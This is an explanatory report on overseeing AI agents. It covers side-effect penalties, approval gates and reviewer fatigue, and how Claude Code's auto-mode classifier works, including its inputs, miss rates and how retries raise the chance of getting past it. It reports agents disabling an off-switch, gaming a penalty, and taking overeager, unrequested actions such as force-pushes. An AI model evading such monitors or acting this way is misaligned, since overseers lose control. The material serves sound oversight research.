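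Caps on individual agents do not limit their combined total. Fifty refund agents, each within its cap, can lose £100,000 a day, so the shop also needs a cap on the account they share. Permissions can also combine. If one agent can read customer records and another can send email outside the company, neither can leak the records alone, but together they can. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes looking for such combinations across a whole organisation at the design stage. That doesn't help when the agents belong to different people. Thousands of applicants may each let an agent send a modest number of job applications, and only the employer who receives them can limit the total.

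### Putting a price on side effects

Researchers have also tried to make an agent's objective count harms that nobody listed. A side-effect penalty plays the part of *w* × *d* in the cheapest-route model. *Be Considerate* (2021) gives a general form in which the agent's reward at each step becomes

*r* − *β* × *d*(*s*, *s*′).

Here *r* is the ordinary reward, *s* is the state of the world after the action, *s*′ is a baseline state, *d* measures the difference between the two states, and *β* is the weight of the penalty.

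Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a measure called attainable utility preservation. They reasoned that a damaging act usually changes what the agent could achieve afterwards, even for goals unrelated to its task. Breaking a vase, for instance, interferes with every goal that involves the vase. The designer therefore gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which it does not pursue but whose attainability it should leave alone:

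Penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σᵢ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

*R*_AUP(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* × Penalty(*s*, *a*) / Scale(*s*)

In these formulas, *s* is the state before the action, and ∅ means doing nothing. *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is how well the agent could do at auxiliary goal *i* if it took action *a* and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Scale(*s*) is the sum of *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅) over the auxiliary goals, and is used to remove the effect of the units.

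Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, with attainable values of 10 and 8 if the agent does nothing, and 6 and 10 if it acts. The penalty is the sum of the changes, 4 + 2 = 6, and the scale is 10 + 8 = 18. With *λ* at 0.67, the paper's default, the agent loses 0.67 × 6/18, or about 0.22, from a reward of 1. The penalty includes improvements because an agent that evades a shutdown keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that.

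Turner and colleagues tested the idea in five small grid worlds, with hazards such as a crate that the agent could push into a corner and not get back out. An agent with the penalty and an accurate model of its world achieved the best outcome in all five, while an ordinary learning agent did so in two. The auxiliary goals were random, and as few as five were enough.

The baseline for measuring an agent's side effects has to be chosen carefully. If the comparison is with the starting state, the agent is penalized for changes it did not cause, and in one test it blocked a moving pallet that it should have left alone. If the comparison is with a world in which the agent had never acted, it can reduce its penalty by undoing its own good work. An agent rewarded for saving a vase from the end of a conveyor belt saved it, collected the reward, and put it back on the belt to break. Making a new comparison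 between action and inaction at each step avoids both problems. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) also found that this baseline worked well, both for attainable utility and for a rival measure based on which states the agent can still reach. But a comparison one step ahead can miss delayed effects. The version without a model of its world disabled its own off-switch because the benefit of staying on had not yet appeared in the comparison.

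The weight *λ* is no easier to set. With a small *λ*, the side effects return. With *λ* above 1, the agents in these tests never finished, because reaching the goal ended the episode and they could no longer pursue any auxiliary goal. The penalty then equalled the scale, which left a negative reward of 1 − *λ*. Turner and colleagues suggest starting high and lowering *λ* until the agent becomes useful, but it could become harmful first.

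The penalty also has a more basic weakness for oversight. It measures changes in the agent's own abilities, and a stranger losing their place in a gym class would barely affect those abilities unless the designer had included a goal about other people's bookings. To include that goal, the designer would still have to foresee the harm.

Researchers have since tried such penalties in harder settings. *Be Considerate* reports that a single learned auxiliary goal was enough to avoid side effects in SafeLife, a more complicated simulated environment. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt the penalty to language models. Several smaller models score each action the agent is considering, and the penalty is the total difference between their scores for that action and for a cautious default. The weight adjusts itself during use:

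new *λ* = old *λ* + *η* × (loss − *α*),

where *α* is the rate of violations that the designer will tolerate and *η* is the step size. With *α* at 10% and *η* at 0.1, a violation with a loss of 1 raises the weight by 0.09 and each clean step lowers it by 0.01, so nine clean steps offset one violation.

An experiment tested this on a text adventure from MACHIAVELLI, a collection of games that records unethical choices, with ten runs of 100 steps for each setting.

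| Setting | Violations | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the safest action | 0% | 35.0 |

The rewards have margins of error of 7 to 13 points, so the first two rows do not differ meaningfully in reward, although violations fell by about two fifths. The Claude model that chose the moves also counted the violations, in separate calls, so any harm it failed to recognise is missing from the table.

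The method handles the choice of weight better than the choice of baseline, because it still assumes that the default action is safe. Declining to book a class is safe, but an agent that runs a hospital's ventilation may cause harm by declining to act. The weight also rises only after something has gone wrong, so the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes, as Overman and Bayati say themselves. A penalty deters harm only when it outweighs the reward, so withholding permission is the better limit for harms that nobody would accept for any reward.

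### Whether advance limits are human oversight

People who set a cap or a penalty do their work before the agent acts, and may never review any individual action. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that work done in advance can still be human oversight. They imagine the head of a research group whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour. If she approves each one, she gains little from having an agent. If she only checks overall patterns from time to time, she may notice a problem too late. For example, over a week the agent might decline many meetings, each for a sensible reason, but disproportionately turn away students who need supervision.

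The proposed remedy is a written "normative agenda". It states the purposes of the work, what the agent may and may not do, and what it should weigh when the rules give no answer, such as her duty to her students. She can test a draft on simulated runs. After the agent has worked under the agenda for a while, she reviews what it did and revises the text. On this account, she oversees the agent because her decisions shape its conduct throughout. The agenda also complements intervention during a run by specifying when the agent must hand a matter back to her.

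The case against counting preset limits as oversight starts from the definition of oversight. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues on a 2025 research seminar, defines it as monitoring and intervening, typically while the system runs. Under this definition, design and training make oversight effective but are not oversight themselves, so the refund cap does not count. Oddly, three of the four people behind the anticipatory account (Baum, Langer and Laux) belonged to the working group that made this distinction.

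*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework from the same seminar, suggests a way to reconcile the two. It also requires people who monitor and intervene, but it counts redesigning a system in response to monitoring as an intervention. By this definition, a shop that reads its refund log every month and adjusts the cap is overseeing its agent. A shop that set the cap two years ago and has not looked since is not overseeing its agent, though the cap is still a safety device and possibly a very good one.

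The distinction matters legally because Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. If a cap were enough, a company could comply without anyone watching the system. In the seminar report, Anne Lauber-Rönsberg reads the Act as requiring oversight during use by someone able to intervene. Baum and colleagues consider their approach compatible with Article 14, but they see it as a complement to such intervention.

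Their account faces a harder problem, because the agenda must contain reasons and not just a closed list of rules. A payment system can enforce a £50 limit without understanding it, but only the agent's own judgement can apply "my students matter". The more fully an agenda expresses what its author cares about, the more it relies on the agent's judgement and the less it limits the agent. Baum and colleagues would combine training with hard technical barriers, but they concede that current agents do not appear to meet their conditions in any demanding sense, and conclude that high-risk uses should wait. They also accept that a documented agenda and regular inspections can create an illusion of control. They intend their framework to make this illusion easier to recognise, but do not claim that it prevents it.

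### How limits loosen in use

The anticipatory account depends on people revising their limits in light of what the agent did. Anthropic's figures on Claude Code, its programming agent, suggest that many people instead revise them to avoid interruptions. The agent may have to ask before running a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer), and users can write "allow-rules" that exempt some commands. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written such a rule. Anthropic puts the share who allowed every command at 5%, and says that another 43% had exempted an interpreter such as Python, which amounts to nearly the same thing because an interpreter runs whatever program it receives.

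If the 5% and the 43% are shares of all active users, as the wording suggests, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. A single rule that broad removes most of the value of a list of permitted actions. The share of users with allow-rules was growing by about one percentage point a week. At some point, 62% had turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

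Anthropic published these numbers to support replacing most of the questions with an automated check. The numbers describe settings and don't measure harm. A session without checks in a disposable sandbox may be safer than one with checks on a laptop full of passwords. The trend is still to be expected, because each interruption takes the user's time immediately, while a broad exemption causes no trouble until something goes wrong, and the harm may then fall on someone else.

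One response is to prevent the people inconvenienced by the most important limits from changing them. Company administrators can fix Claude Code's default mode centrally, and its automatic mode ignores allow-rules broad enough to run arbitrary code. Another response is to let exemptions expire. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* cites the Unix command sudo, which raises a user's privileges for a particular task but not permanently. However, an agent whose exemptions expire has to ask again, and a user tired of questions may approve the next request without reading it.

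## People who approve actions and supervise running agents

When an agent's limits allow an action, a person can decide whether the agent takes it. The person can approve or reject requests before the agent acts, or watch the agent work and step in. In the second case, the agent continues until the person objects, so supervision has no effect if the person isn't paying attention.

### The parts of an approval gate

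*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes six choices in designing the approval gate: what the person approves, how finely the gate divides the work, what triggers a request, which answers the person can give, how much information the request includes, and what the designer does about fatigue. Most of the 15 systems it examined request approval for single commands or calls to other software.

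A single command is often hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits all the code in that script. The paper analyzes 290 incident reports and attributes 31 partly to requests that showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. The two groups overlap, since problems with user review contributed to only 105 reports in all. Incident reports record failures, so these numbers don't show how often an uninformative request is harmless.

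A better approval request describes the action's effect. Andrew Bird might well have agreed if his agent had asked to "send a cancellation for booking 5127", but he would presumably have refused if it had asked to remove another member from the waiting list. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) proposes a tool called Caper that first runs each command in a sandbox, so that the approver judges what the command did there. It also describes YoloFS, which lets the agent work in a staging area, and a person reviews the accumulated changes before they become final.

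Even when an approval gate sets no deadline, users feel pressure to answer quickly because they want to finish the task and the agent waits for each answer. At 30 seconds each, 200 requests take 100 minutes, which is probably more than the user hoped to spend on the whole task.

A person asked to approve an action can usually answer yes, no or some form of "don't ask again". Some systems also let the person add a comment or change the proposal, which makes a refusal more useful. If the agent takes the easiest route available, a bare "no" rules out only that route, and the agent tries the next easiest. A reason such as "don't touch other people's bookings" rules out every route that would do so, provided that the agent follows it.

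The six design choices don't cover what happens if the person does not answer. If the agent waits, a job left overnight may stop at its first request, and users will learn to turn the gate off before they leave. If silence counts as a refusal, the agent may look for another route with nobody watching. If silence counts as consent, the gate only delays the action. Waiting is the safest rule for an action that is hard to undo, and its inconvenience is a reason to keep such requests few.

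### A test with 1,053 people

A clear permission request doesn't help if the person doesn't read it. In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on how often people stop a dangerous command. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no real effect. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

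Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, a false-negative rate of 86.4%. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused 6 that the check had allowed.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
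| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the check would have stopped 943 commands (137 + 800 + 6), only six more than the check alone. The combined rate is 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the check alone.

The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the check missed. At their overall rate of 13.6%, they would have caught about 16 if their mistakes were unrelated to the check's. They caught 5% of the commands that the check missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. A difference this large would seldom arise by chance, so the commands that the check missed were probably harder for people to recognise as well. A human second reviewer is then less likely to catch the commands that the check misses, which are the ones that most need a second review.

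Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the check's rate stayed the same. Some of the decline is probably due to fatigue, and some may be due to selection, if people who approve without reading get through more requests and so make up more of the late group. Even early in a session, testers approved about five in six of the dangerous commands, so shorter sessions would solve only a small part of the problem.

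The testers had no stake in the code, and someone whose own database is about to be deleted may read more carefully. On the other hand, knowing they were being evaluated could have made the testers more careful. Anthropic also sells the product that contains the check. It gives no false-positive rate from the experiment for either the testers or the check, so the 89% doesn't show how much harmless work the check would have held up. The experiment is strong evidence that people who approve a stream of requests in an unfamiliar project miss most of the dangerous ones, but the 13.6% is a poor estimate for an engineer guarding a system she built.

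Anthropic's data from real use partly addresses the complaint about stakes. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. However, a model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

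### Single commands and whole plans

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the agent's plans. Anthropic takes the first figure as a sign that many people click without reading, but the approval rate alone can't show this. If 2% of actions are harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 98% of all actions, while a reviewer who refuses 3% at random approves 97% and catches only 3% of the harmful ones. Anthropic's interpretation is plausible because of the tester experiment.

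The 39% is also ambiguous because users may reject a safe plan when they prefer a different design. Still, people who reject a plan have usually read at least part of it. Users also see a plan before they have turned to something else, and it describes the result they care about in ordinary language, whereas a command comes up in the middle of the work and concerns a step they hoped to delegate.

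Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), asking how they reviewed an agent's code and how they approved its actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who did not. This may be because heavy users both hear of more incidents and approve more freely, but the result still gives little reason to expect warnings to help much. The answers are self-reports from volunteers, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

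It makes sense, then, for an agent that can ask the user only a limited number of questions to ask some of them at the planning stage. But the plan has to mention the harmful step, and a plan to "see whether Andrew can move up the waiting list" would have passed review. The agent also has to keep to the plan, and users tend to assume that it does. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they relied on the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done. Approving a plan is safer if the system compares the agent's actions with the plan and asks the user again when they differ.

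### Watching an agent at work

A supervisor watches a stream of commands, results and explanations, and receives no requests for approval. The supervisor can interrupt, redirect or stop the agent, but has to notice the problem and act before the harmful action is complete.

The stream of agent messages can be very long. Passi and Singh's *The Oversight Fallacy* describes a test of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words when asked which two birthplaces of American presidents are farthest apart from west to east. Reading the messages at 240 words a minute takes half an hour.

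An agent's turn, the time from when it starts working until it stops, varies too much in length for one style of supervision. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people used Claude Code and other agents built on its models, found that half of Claude Code's turns last no more than about 45 seconds. By January 2026, one in a thousand turns lasted more than 45 minutes. A supervisor can easily miss something in a short turn, and few people will watch a log attentively through a long one.

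In the same study, users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with around 750 sessions. Interruptions also rise, from 5% of turns among users with about ten sessions to around 9% among experienced users. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the change less favourably, saying that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit, because the interruption rate nearly doubles but users still leave about nine turns in ten uninterrupted.

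The reasons for interrupting matter more than the rate. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17% of cases, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users already had what they needed, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Some corrections surely prevented harm, but most of these reasons concern whether the work is going well for the user, so they are weak evidence that the user would notice harm to somebody else. Anthropic also reports the two trends as separate averages, so we can't tell whether the people who approve everything are the ones who interrupt. People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

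The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched their agents run. They mostly assigned small, quick tasks and looked at the results. When they suspected trouble during a run, it was often because of an indirect sign, such as the run taking unusually long. Correcting the agent at that point was unreliable, and one developer preferred to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

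Their reviews afterwards relied on shortcuts. Besides trusting the plan, they treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed summaries for anything odd, and deferred to the agent on subjects they didn't know. One, who had not known the programming language Go a month earlier, had released a feature written in it and admitted to being unable to judge Go code. These shortcuts save a lot of time and often work. But they all fail at once when an agent writes a sensible plan, passes its tests and does something harmful that neither the plan nor the tests cover.

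The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and the interviewers and 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft. Agents now take on longer tasks, so checking only the finished result is likely to be riskier than it was for this group.

### Four conditions for stepping in

Passi and Singh argue that a person can step in effectively only with adequate *knowledge* of what the agent can do and how it fails, sufficient *observation* of what it is doing, meaningful *control* over its behaviour, and the chance of *timely intervention*. Designers tend to provide the last, usually as a pause button or a confirmation request, because the others are harder to build. In the gym case, Bird probably did not know that his agent could cancel a stranger's place, he did not see the request before the agent sent it, and he could no longer reverse it by the time he read about it.

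Their evidence comes partly from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that was testing agents on ordinary research tasks. One task used videos of fruit flies exposed to a small light. The agent was supposed to calculate each fly's average speed with the light on and with it off, then average the results across the group. It produced a tidy file with values inside the permitted range. The researchers discovered only when they reviewed its procedure that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong."

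Another task was to decide, for each moment of video, whether a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. The researcher could check the work by looking at two lines on a plot. A walking fly moves its left and right legs alternately, so one line should rise as the other falls. If this didn't happen, something had gone wrong early on. This is a good cue because it takes seconds to read and points to a definite fault.

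The same plot could miss a smaller error. Some programming languages number the first item in a list 0 and others number it 1. An agent that moved data between them without adjusting could attach every label to the wrong frame of video, yet the lines would still alternate and the code would run without errors. Selected cues make supervision feasible, but they reveal only the faults that whoever chose them had in mind. For a booking agent, a useful cue would be the number of other people's reservations it has changed.

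The team mostly examined outputs and records after each run instead of watching its agents continuously. This is sensible for a benchmark because a wrong answer about flies harms nobody before the team reviews it. The fieldwork covers one laboratory, so it illustrates how a wrong procedure can look right but not how often this happens.

### Why reviewers lose attention and skill

Better cues help only a person who is still able and willing to use them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing agents wears down the abilities it requires. They bring together several effects that operate over different periods and need different remedies.

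Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, can affect a reviewer from the first request. A related effect, anchoring, makes people more likely to agree with an answer if they see it before forming their own. Approval requests encourage anchoring because they show the reviewer an action the agent has already chosen. The tester experiment doesn't show why so many people approved a dangerous command early on, but possible explanations include automation bias and indifference to somebody else's test environment.

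Fatigue builds up over a session. Each request takes a little effort to review and nearly all turn out to be harmless, so people gradually stop examining them. Rest should restore some attention, but it will do much less to reduce automation bias, which doesn't depend on being tired.

People lose skills over months or years. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation. The more a system does by itself, the less its operators practise and the less they know about its current state. When the system fails, they have to take over the cases it could not handle, with less preparation than before. A programmer who only approves an agent's code may slowly lose the ability to spot its errors.

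The evidence is uneven. Anthropic's experiment measured a decline within a session, and the developer interviews show people losing touch with the code they have to judge. For long-term loss of skill, Mitchell and colleagues rely mostly on research into automation in general and on early studies of people who use AI for tasks such as writing essays. The effect on people who oversee agents is therefore a reasonable expectation, though they treat it as established. Samir Passi also co-wrote the developer study and the laboratory fieldwork, so the agreement among the three works is not fully independent.

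Training an agent on users' approvals poses a further risk, which is still hypothetical. Each approval from a tired reviewer would count as a success, so the agent may learn, without anyone intending it, to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that win approval whether or not the action was sound.

One objection is that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan that is already under way. This difference makes the task harder, but it doesn't show that people cannot learn it. Experienced users of Claude Code do change how they supervise, but there is no evidence that they catch more harmful actions as a result.

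### How often to ask

The simplest policy is to require approval of every action. Nobody then has to predict which actions will be harmful, because a person reviews every request, including one to cancel a stranger's booking. This works well enough for an agent that acts a few times a day. When there are hundreds of requests, people approve them without reading or turn off the approval requirement. In its February study, Anthropic advises lawmakers against requiring approval of every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells agents and so has an interest in that conclusion, but the incident reports also support it. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

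Under a more selective policy, an agent asks for approval only at certain points, depending on how risky, sensitive or hard to reverse an action is. OpenAI promised something similar when it introduced an agent mode for ChatGPT, saying in an announcement quoted by Passi and Singh that ChatGPT requests permission "before taking actions of consequence." In Anthropic's sample of almost a million actions by agents built on its models, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, so requiring approval for those alone would produce about 8 requests per 1,000 actions. Claude made that estimate from individual actions, without seeing the customer's wider system. A reversible action can also do harm before anyone reverses it.

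*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform where agents help run scientific computations, and it illustrates how to choose the points at which an agent must ask for approval. The agent can read files and logs without approval. In the platform's "approve" mode, it can also edit files in the user's own project folders without asking. It must ask before it writes anywhere else, because a change to certain settings files could loosen its own permissions. This rule is particularly sensible, since an approval requirement offers little protection if the agent can remove it by accident. The agent must also ask before it submits a computation, even if the user has turned off requests for routine commands.

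The chosen approval points have to cover the harmful routes, which are hard to foresee. Requiring approval for payments and deletions might have missed the gym cancellation if the software had classed it as a routine booking request. Some versions of the policy also ask fewer questions as an agent proves reliable, but Passi and Singh note that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee because people become complacent. Asking less often doesn't guarantee careful answers either, since many testers approved the dangerous command before they had seen many requests.

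Mitchell and colleagues would start from what the reviewer needs. Developers could have reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's proposal, or ask them what an approval assumes. They could also group related actions so that a person can judge a complete piece of work. Deployers could schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks, and have them regularly do the work without AI. They should also avoid making someone who benefits from an action its only reviewer, especially when the action could harm third parties. Bird stood to gain from the cancellation, and although he objected to it, another user might not have.

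Most of these measures come from research on other kinds of automation, and Mitchell and colleagues present them as proposals to test. The measures also take time, and the researchers concede that people may dislike systems that make them think harder. But developers do not seem to want unlimited autonomy for their agents. Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them grant more autonomy, and in over half of the responses, developers wanted agents to be bounded, observable or reversible.

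Selective approval and redesigned requests complement each other because reviewers have more time for each request and better information for judging it. Approving every action is still reasonable when actions are few and the stakes are high.

### Measuring a reviewer

A deployer that depends on people to catch harmful actions can measure how many they catch, most directly by planting test cases, as Anthropic did. The deployer inserts requests it knows are harmful, makes sure that approving them has no effect, and counts the refusals. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missed cases could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining.

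A few planted cases are not enough to measure one reviewer's catch rate precisely. A reviewer who catches 18 out of 20 has an observed rate of 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. With 180 out of 200, the interval narrows to between 85% and 94%. If a reviewer handles 200 requests a day and one in 100 is planted, collecting 20 cases takes ten working days and collecting 200 takes 100. Pooling a team's results is faster, but it can hide one member who approves everything.

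The planted cases have to resemble the harm that the deployer fears. A command that erases a disk tests only whether reviewers are paying attention, while a cancellation with a stranger's booking number in it tests whether they understand what they are approving. Planting may also make reviewers check more carefully. If one real request in 1,000 is harmful and one in 100 is planted, a reviewer sees ten planted cases for every real harmful one. The extra care is useful while the planting continues, but the measured detection rate may not hold once it stops.

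The deployer has to count mistaken refusals as well as missed cases. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares three arrangements for people without a professional software background: rules they wrote themselves, approval of each action, and automated review. For each, it records whether the agent completed the required actions, how much overreach the arrangement blocked, how many requests people received and how much time they spent. The requests describe the action without recommending approval, to avoid steering the answer.

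Deployers can also look for warning signs in ordinary records. Mitchell and colleagues mention review times that shrink while approval rates stay the same, rarer refusals, and reviewers who don't ask for more information when the stakes rise. Such signs are ambiguous, since fewer interventions may mean a better agent, a less attentive reviewer or both. At Anthropic, for example, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. Planted cases help to tell a better agent from a less attentive reviewer because they remain just as harmful when the agent improves.

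Measuring reviewers in these ways is also workplace surveillance, and managers may use the data to judge employees. If pay or promotion depends on the score, reviewers have a reason to learn to recognize planted cases rather than harmful actions. Deployers can reduce that incentive by varying the cases and using the results mainly to change the approval requests, workload and schedule.

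## Automated checks that decide which actions a person sees

An automated check can review every action without fatigue and pass on only the few that need a person's attention. Claude Code's auto mode, released in March 2026, is a well-documented example. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the default for interactive sessions on every plan. In its launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic still recommended using it in isolated environments and warned that the check might allow a risky action if the user's intent was ambiguous or if the check had too little information about the environment.

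### One command from request to refusal

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* adapts an example from the company's incident log. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a project's code, stored on the user's machine or on a server that colleagues may share. The agent listed the branches on the server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them.

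In auto mode, Claude Code first checks an action against a fixed list of tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files. Actions that use these tools run immediately, as do commands the user has exempted with a narrow rule. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without review, because the user can inspect them later in the project's version history. The deletion fits none of these categories, so it goes to a classifier, a language model that allows or blocks it. Web requests and changes outside the project folder also go to the classifier.

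The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it answers only yes or no to whether the action should be blocked, with an instruction to block when in doubt. If it answers no, the action runs. If it answers yes, it processes the same text again, this time with an instruction to reason carefully before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the second, which takes more time and computation, is seldom needed. Here the second stage should block the command, because the request was vague, the deletion would be irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

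Claude Code then tells the agent why the action was refused and instructs it to find a safer approach without trying to get around the block. The agent might delete only the local branches, or ask which ones the user meant. It can keep working until it has had three refusals in a row or 20 in one session. Claude Code then stops the agent and goes back to asking a person. If the agent is running where there is nobody to ask, the process ends.

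### What the classifier reads

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations, because an agent trying to finish its task could mislead the classifier with a claim such as "the user implicitly approved it earlier." It also removes the results of commands, such as the text of web pages, because planted instructions usually arrive in those results. A separate scan searches the results for planted instructions and adds a warning for the agent if it finds any.

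Anthropic tried other combinations of inputs on its collection of overeager actions. The classifier did worse with the explanations and results left in. With only the commands, it missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for. The classifier needs the user's messages because the same command may be authorised in one session and not in another.

Without these results, if an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that number, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked it up or made it up. In the gym case, the classifier would have received Andrew Bird's question and a cancellation with a booking number, but not the waiting list. It might still have blocked the cancellation, because its instructions treat "can we fix this?" as a question, not an order. They also treat anything the agent chooses by itself as unauthorised until the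 user says otherwise.

The text of a command can also hide what it does, as with the setup script described earlier. *Shall We Approve?* tested reviewers on 102 tasks in which a tool the user had asked for also destroyed a protected file. Each task had a harmless twin with the same request and the same command. An AI reviewer that read the whole dialogue blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins, and 17.6% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm. When the reviewer also received a report of what the command had done in a sandbox, it blocked 1% of the twins, and harm fell to 7.8%. Asking the reviewer to predict the effects reduced harm to 3.9%, but it still blocked 61.8% of the twins.

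In the same test, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm under auto mode. However, the researchers used an OpenAI model as the classifier and an agent from a third company, so the figure is better evidence about judging commands by their text than about Anthropic's product. Effects are also hard to observe when they occur on someone else's server. A rehearsal of the gym cancellation would have cancelled the booking if the network was on, and would have shown only an attempt to connect if it was off.

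By August 2026, Anthropic had restored some of the missing context. The classifier now receives the repository's current state before a command that could discard unsaved work, and information on whether the destination is public or private before a code upload. Because this context consists of selected facts about the surroundings, the agent has little room to use it to persuade the classifier.

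### The error rates of March 2026

Anthropic measured both stages on three sets of actions. The first had harmless actions from 10,000 tool calls in its employees' ordinary work. The second had overeager actions from 52 real cases that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. The third had 1,000 artificial attempts to send out confidential data.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
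|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also releases some harmful actions that the first stage had caught.

The 17% miss rate represents nine misses in 52 cases, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 30%. The 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of cases, and Anthropic doesn't explain why. The cases also include only harm that employees noticed, and harm they overlooked may be harder for a classifier to recognise too. In the study with paid testers, the check missed only 11%, but those commands were clearly dangerous.

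In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly judged that the user had consented to it. For example, one user asked an agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the agent tried a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. The classifier identified the force-push but treated the request as permission for it. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

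This kind of mistake is hard to eliminate because people delegate in general terms. A classifier that allowed only actions the user had described exactly would block most of the useful things an agent does, and describing every action exactly would be almost as much work for the user as doing the task.

### How many alarms are true

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions an hour and one of them is harmful. The full pipeline blocks about four of the 999 harmless actions (0.4%) and catches the harmful one 83% of the time. It therefore raises about five alarms an hour, of which about 17% are true. The first stage alone would catch the harmful action 93% of the time, but it would also block about 85 harmless ones, so about 1% of its roughly 86 alarms would be true.

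If a person spent 30 seconds on each alarm, reviewing the first stage's alarms would take 43 minutes of every hour, and reviewing the full pipeline's would take less than three. The first stage's queue would contain roughly one more harmful action every ten hours, among some 780 extra alarms. A reviewer who has dismissed hundreds of false alarms may well dismiss the true one too, so the first stage would probably lose most of its advantage in practice.

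The false alarm rate behind these numbers was measured on ordinary work, and the miss rate on a small collection of incidents. The share of harmful actions is an assumption, and the result is sensitive to it. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, only about 2% of the full pipeline's alarms are for harmful actions.

In auto mode, refusals go to the agent first, and a person hears of them only after 20 in total or three in a row. At five refusals an hour, most of them false alarms, the agent would reach the limit of 20 in about four hours. The limit of three in a row matters more when the agent keeps trying after a refusal. If the check had an independent 17% chance of missing each harmful attempt, at least one of three attempts would succeed 43% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because a classifier that blocks one version of a harmful command will often block the next, and because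 the agent usually tries something safer.

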